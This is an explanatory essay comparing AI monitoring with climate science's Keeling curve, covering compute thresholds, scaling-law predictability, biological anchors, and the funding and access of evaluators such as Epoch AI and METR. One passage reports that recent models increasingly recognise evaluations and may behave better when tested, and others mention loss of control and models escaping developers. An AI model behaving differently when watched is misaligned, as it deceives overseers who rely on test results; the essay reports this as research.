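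The EU's rule has held up better because its threshold is lower and can be overridden. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as capabilities and number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. The threshold therefore works much like the filter Heim and Koessler described. Under SB 53, a state agency will instead recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

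A threshold could also be set relative to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, while better methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

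## The missing link from compute to danger

Compute thresholds use the amount of training compute as a warning sign, but no formula converts compute into danger. Climate scientists have a formula for estimating eventual warming from the carbon dioxide concentration measured at Mauna Loa.

### From parts per million to degrees

The extra heat that carbon dioxide traps grows with the logarithm of its concentration:

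extra heat, in watts per square metre ≈ 5.35 × ln(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

Every doubling therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. The planet warms until it sends that much more heat back into space. Climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming from one doubling, which gives:

eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

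The global average carbon dioxide concentration in 2025 was 426.8 ppm, or 1.53 times the level in 1750. The extra heat is 5.35 × ln(1.53), or about 2.3 watts per square metre. With S = 3 °C, the eventual warming is 3 × log₂(1.53), or about 1.8 °C. This is the warming from carbon dioxide alone if its concentration stayed at that level for centuries, until the oceans had finished warming. Other greenhouse gases add to it, and particles that reflect sunlight reduce it.

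In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put S between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The choice of S makes a large difference:

| S | Eventual warming at the 2025 level | Concentration that would eventually bring 2 °C |
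|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C (bottom of Charney's range) | 0.9 °C | 703 ppm |
| 2.5 °C (bottom of the IPCC's range) | 1.5 °C | 486 ppm |
| 3 °C | 1.8 °C | 443 ppm |
| 4 °C (top of the IPCC's range) | 2.5 °C | 395 ppm |
| 4.5 °C (top of Charney's range) | 2.8 °C | 380 ppm |

A similar formula for AI would have to go from compute to loss, then to test scores, then to the ability to do real work, and finally to harm. Scaling laws predict loss from compute well, often to within a percent or two, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

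### From loss to test scores

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on particular tests can stay flat over a wide range of compute and then jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from several model families. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

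| Task | Model in which the ability appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13-billion-parameter version | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, full size | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | Google's PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

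The amount of compute needed for a given ability varies between models. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much as GPT-3 for three-digit arithmetic. Experts could also misjudge why performance stayed flat as compute grew. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and more compute.

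Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. The chance that a model gets one token right is roughly e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly as loss falls. But suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If errors in the digits are independent, the chance of success is the chance for one digit raised to the fifth power:

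| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

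This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. Wei and colleagues had found six tasks on which the models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance, and they couldn't tell from the loss when the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think the argument fully rules out emergence. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right measure for dangerous abilities. A model that gets nine of the ten steps in a network attack right may achieve nothing, while a slightly better model breaks in.

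Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. For *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to results from 11 model designs at 36 sizes, then tested the curves on larger models he had left out. The predictions of overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average when compute grew tenfold. Over half of the single tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, and scores from weak models alone were a poor guide to a steep rise later.

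*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) improved predictions by using a model's scores on ordinary tests instead of its compute. Across 77 models from 21 families, a single number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family, that number rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families got much more ability from the same compute than others.

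Ruan and colleagues used only weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Predictions based on training compute were much less accurate. The new method also predicted GPT-4's results on a test of AI agents from models that scored over 10 points lower. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and when they tested them on 20 newer models four months later, the predictions held up well. The method is most useful to a developer that trains its next model in much the same way as its last. It's less useful to outsiders who have only a compute figure, since they don't know how efficiently the developer used that compute.

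*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Which of two training datasets seemed better on a question-answering test also depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on code. OpenAI's 2026 curve uses loss measured only on code.

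Some of this irregularity probably comes from the experiments rather than the models. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but it did show one in a study with a wider range of losses. Better methods also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks and cut the average error from 3.56% to 1.99%. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. These tests are closer to the abilities that worry people than most of the 46 tasks were.

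In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. They add that these abilities are often hard to predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the point more strongly when OpenAI published its losses in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes him saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He exaggerated slightly, because OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's programming results from smaller models. But he is right about the abilities that matter most. No scaling law linked a loss of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki has no formula for which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

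### From scores to useful work

Higher test scores don't translate directly into useful work either, and the best measurement of this gap comes from software. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source programs, and automatic tests grade the fixes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these programs reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.) The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

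METR also had the reviewers assess 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, approval was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some fixes were badly written or ignored a project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Approval also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak because the standard error was 5.5 points and this difference shrank when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

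The gap isn't a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, which can reject other correct fixes. METR checked a small sample and found this in one of 27 problems.

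The relation between test scores and useful work probably differs between writing software, running a laboratory and breaking into a network, and someone would have to measure it again as models improve. A forecaster therefore can't apply METR's result to other work by halving every score.

### From ability to harm

The link between ability and harm has the least data. Randomised trials can measure part of it by giving some people an AI model and others only ordinary sources, then comparing how well they do a task. In February 2026, Luca Righetti of METR published lessons from helping to run such a trial in biology. These trials can measure how much a model helps someone do a task, but not how many people would try to do harm with it.

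In August 2026 METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Even if discoveries of software flaws had clearly risen, it would be hard to estimate the resulting harm, because defenders can fix the same flaws that attackers exploit.

For misuse to cause damage, someone must want to do it, get access to a capable model, get past its safeguards and carry out the rest of the plan. For developers to lose control of an AI, it must tend to act against their wishes and their monitoring must fail. Compute doesn't determine any of these things. If four such factors were each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, their product would typically be uncertain by a factor of about nine with independent errors, or 81 with errors that all ran the same way.

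Developers and governments can also change these factors. A company might release a stronger model with much better safeguards, or let only defenders use it at first, so the risk could fall for a while even as ability rises. The risk could also jump without any new training if someone stole a model its developer had kept private. By contrast, a molecule of carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat regardless of who released it or why.

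Measuring how a model tends to behave is itself difficult. In a November 2026 note for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Keeling didn't have this problem, because sampling air doesn't change its carbon dioxide concentration.

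### Biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to find a number like climate sensitivity for AI is by Ajeya Cotra, then at the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", which might raise world economic growth from about 3% to 30% a year. This is a level of ability and economic impact, not of harm, but it would at least give the compute chart a meaningful level to reach. Her formula was:

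training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience at human speed. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. It could be a second for predicting a word and years for learning to carry out long plans.
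- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires. A larger model needs more of them.

Cotra was least sure about H, so she treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. She added three more from biology and gave each a probability:

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
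| Lifetime | 1,000 times the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
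| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | – | 10% |

The medians span 14 orders of magnitude, and the probabilities are Cotra's own judgements. The inputs were rough. For the evolution figure, she assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a tiny worm (10^4 operations per second), and multiplied their combined computing power by 10^16 seconds of evolution.

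All the estimates assume 2020 methods. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 imply that 2 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $40 million, and at that price the medium-horizon run would cost $60,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. Any date for transformative AI therefore depended heavily on how fast chips got cheaper and methods improved. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

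Scott Alexander's 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls the forecast's premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. His explanation, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, is that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but methods improved by about 200% a year, much faster than she had assumed. Tripling every year for six years cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 700, which would lower the medium-horizon estimate from 3 × 10^34 to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP.

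Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5%, partly because rich companies could already afford training runs not far below the size it predicted and had not produced transformative AI. This was a reasonable argument in 2020, but low estimates look better now. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If methods tripled in efficiency every year, matching a 10^26 FLOP run with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 70 times the lifetime hypothesis's median estimate but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon hypothesis's. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems but has not raised economic growth tenfold, so nobody yet knows which hypothesis was closest.

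### How useful is an uncertain number?

Charney's range spans a factor of three, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Governments nonetheless agreed in 2015 on limits to warming. So a warning doesn't need a precise formula, and it would be unfair to dismiss warnings about AI merely because nobody can say how much compute is dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defended her method on similar grounds. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but argued in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. Exponential growth helps with this, because compute growing fivefold a year would cross all 14 orders of magnitude in 20 years. But by Alexander's account, an error about the speed of algorithmic progress was enough to make the central forecast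 about 20 years too late, so the limits were less secure than they looked.

The limits on climate sensitivity have a much firmer basis than Cotra's estimates. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 more watts per square metre. Without any feedbacks, the planet sheds about 3.2 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so the doubling would warm it by about 1.2 °C. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from clouds. Scientists can check the result against past ice ages and the warming since the nineteenth century. Cotra had no comparable physics to start from, and no past case of transformative AI to check her estimates against.

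Climate sensitivity is measured in degrees of warming, and researchers can study what another degree does to crops, sea level or deaths from heat, even if they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The nearest equivalents for AI are test scores and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Nobody has established how much harm goes with another point or hour.

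Climate sensitivity changes little over a few decades, so researchers in 1979 and 2021 were estimating nearly the same quantity. But the compute needed for a given ability falls every year as methods improve, so an estimate can be badly out of date before anyone has had time to refine it. Predicting ability from loss instead of compute accounts for better pretraining methods, but not for gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can test a model directly for a dangerous ability without any formula, but only once the model exists. Charney's panel, by contrast, could estimate the effect of doubled carbon dioxide when the level was still below 340 ppm.

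## Who keeps the record in climate science and in AI

Charney's panel had 21 years of carbon dioxide readings, largely because Keeling kept persuading reluctant officials to pay for them. He needed nobody's permission to sample the air, so the main threat to his record was a lack of money. The organisations that monitor AI have raised money more easily, but they can't see most of what happens inside an AI company unless the company gives them access.

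### Many stations and one scale

Scripps and NOAA still measure carbon dioxide side by side at NOAA's Mauna Loa observatory, so the 2022 lava flow interrupted both programmes. Keeling's son Ralph has led the Scripps programme since his father died in 2005.

If Mauna Loa closed, other stations would still show the rise in carbon dioxide, because the gas spreads around the globe within a year or so. NOAA's network covers about 100 places, and a European network has 38 stations. At Baring Head, on the coast near Wellington, New Zealand's scientists have measured carbon dioxide since 1972, the longest continuous record in the Southern Hemisphere. They use readings taken in southerly winds, which bring air from across a vast stretch of ocean.

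The laboratories can compare their carbon dioxide readings because they all calibrate against one World Meteorological Organization scale. They occasionally take turns measuring the same cylinders of air and compare the results. They aim to agree within 0.1 ppm in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.05 ppm in the Southern Hemisphere, where carbon dioxide levels vary less. NOAA maintains the scale, so the network depends more on one US agency than the number of stations suggests.

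### Paying for routine measurements

The US Weather Bureau paid for Keeling's first analysers during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of Earth measurements. Keeling's memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), describes how budget cuts ended continuous measurement at the South Pole in the mid-1960s. The monthly record at Mauna Loa has no values for February to April 1964.

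Three missing months did little harm, since scientists could fill the gap from the regular seasonal cycle. A permanent closure would have been far worse. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) reports Ralph Keeling's view that the observatory might have shut in the 1960s if his father had not convinced funders that the work was more than "routine monitoring". Ralph Keeling compared the carbon dioxide record with surveys of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. If scientists had measured carbon dioxide as rarely as they surveyed those currents, they would have needed decades to get convincing evidence of a rise.

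Research agencies prefer to fund discoveries, and another month of readings is seldom one. After NOAA set up its own instruments in 1974, officials could also ask why the government should pay for two sets of measurements on the same mountain. The second set looks like waste in a budget, although it is the best check on the first.

Like his father, Ralph Keeling had trouble funding the record. In 2013 he appealed to the public for donations, and the next year Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and his wife Wendy gave $500,000 over five years.

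The most serious recent threat came in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed abolishing NOAA's research office and closing the Mauna Loa Observatory in its budget request for the following year. Congress rejected most of these cuts in a spending law passed in January 2026, but it has to approve the money again every year. The station recorded the 2026 peak in May as usual.

### Who pays the AI monitors

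Four organisations do much of the public monitoring of AI. Epoch AI and METR produce most of the series described so far. Stanford University's AI Index has published a yearly collection of AI statistics since 2017. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities.

| | Who pays | Access | Limits on publishing | Do others repeat the measurements? |
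|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly one donor, plus paid work for companies and governments | Mainly public information and released models | Few, except in some confidential consulting | Others can check the public data, but few make their own compute estimates |
| METR | Donors, plus a small European Union contract | Released models, and internal models and documents by agreement | Companies can redact confidential information | Others have reanalysed its public data but can't repeat its work inside companies |
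| AI Index | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Mainly public information | Few | It mostly compiles other people's figures |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | It withholds sensitive results | Occasionally, in joint tests with its US counterpart |

These organisations are less separate than Scripps and NOAA. The AI Index worked with Epoch AI on its estimates of training costs, so their agreement on those costs is not an independent check. The UK institute helps fund METR, and METR has paid Epoch AI to help build a software benchmark.

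Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her biological anchors forecast. Epoch AI lists $47.8 million in donations from it since 2022, about 96% of the money from all listed donations with a stated amount. The latest, in October 2026, was $22.7 million, about 45 times the Schmidts' gift to the Keeling curve. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI, but it has long funded work on AI's dangers, so a sceptic of those dangers might reasonably want compute estimates from a second source with a different funder.

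Epoch AI also works for the companies whose models it measures. OpenAI paid it to create the FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch AI presented in November 2024 without naming the sponsor. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be allowed to disclose it. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

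The episode damaged trust, but Epoch AI still published results its client would not have liked. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably let its version use more computation. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's December score was false, though it does show why someone other than the developer should run the test.

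Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger clients, which include Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. In 2026 OpenAI paid it for two more projects, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI looks for full editorial independence when it chooses such work, and has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a small stake in the industry's success.

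METR's rules are stricter. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computation from the companies. It lost little by refusing the money, since donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

Other evaluators set different limits on their funding. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to publishing these shares every year and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from working on evaluations of that developer. This disclosure is admirably open, but Transluce now assesses OpenAI from inside while getting about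 a third of its income from employees of OpenAI's main competitor.

### What the companies let evaluators publish

METR can sometimes evaluate a model without its developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developers and three without. Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Outsiders can also pay to use most closed models once they are on sale.

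Outsiders can test a closed model before its release only if the developer cooperates, and the developer sets the timetable. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. But METR had little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and warned that it might have found higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

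Access became much deeper in 2026. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks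 a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's first large study from inside the company came out three weeks later. It had begun in August, under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a multiple of 1.3 or three would not be surprising.

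Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Outsiders can partly check the doubling against public benchmark scores. They can't check METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration this way, and that figure matters more to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development. Critics can redo NOAA's calculations from public data, but they have to trust METR's judgement of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

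Some secrecy is reasonable. In an earlier case, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. METR also keeps secrets internally. At the strictest of its six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing (METR 2026). But the most commercially valuable facts are often the ones a monitor most needs. Anthropic gives compute and training information as its examples of what it can't publish for commercial reasons.

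OpenAI made similar arrangements in November 2026 with the assessors METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more in AI than in climate science, because a report on a model can be out of date within months.

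Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that such people would meet the legal standard for an accountant auditing a company's books.

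Gyges is right that Anthropic has power over METR, since it could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. But the charge of dependence looks weaker after November, when METR published a disagreement with Anthropic that a captive evaluator would have had little reason to publish. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

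### Governments as monitors

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had helped lead the AI Index, argued that traditional lawmaking was too slow for AI. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials would notice a dangerous new ability early. They suggested starting with small pilot projects.

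Britain has come closest to doing this. In 2023 it committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which now employs its own researchers to test leading models, often before release. The United States set up a similar body within the Commerce Department. The two bodies jointly tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, which is about as close as AI has come to Scripps and NOAA working side by side. Neither body has a general legal right to see an unreleased model, and neither publishes a single long-running series that the public could follow like the Keeling curve.

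Anthropic and other private companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves the companies free to negotiate the terms, including what the evaluators may publish.

Outsiders can test released models, count chip sales and photograph data centres without anyone's consent, and a government could pay for all of this at modest cost by the industry's standards. A public body would fill a real gap by running one fixed set of tests on every released model for ten years, since private donors may tire of paying for such repetitive work, as Keeling's funders did. But these tests would miss the models that companies use internally before release, and those may be the first to speed up AI research or escape their developers' control. Carbon dioxide has no equivalent of an unreleased model, because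 emissions from even a power station run in secret end up in the air that everyone samples.

A government could make up for this with legal powers, and the EU's AI Act partly does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. The power is narrower than free sampling, because the Commission needs grounds to use it and the law may not cover a model that a company never places on the European market. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so its measurements could inform regulators for years without becoming a public record.
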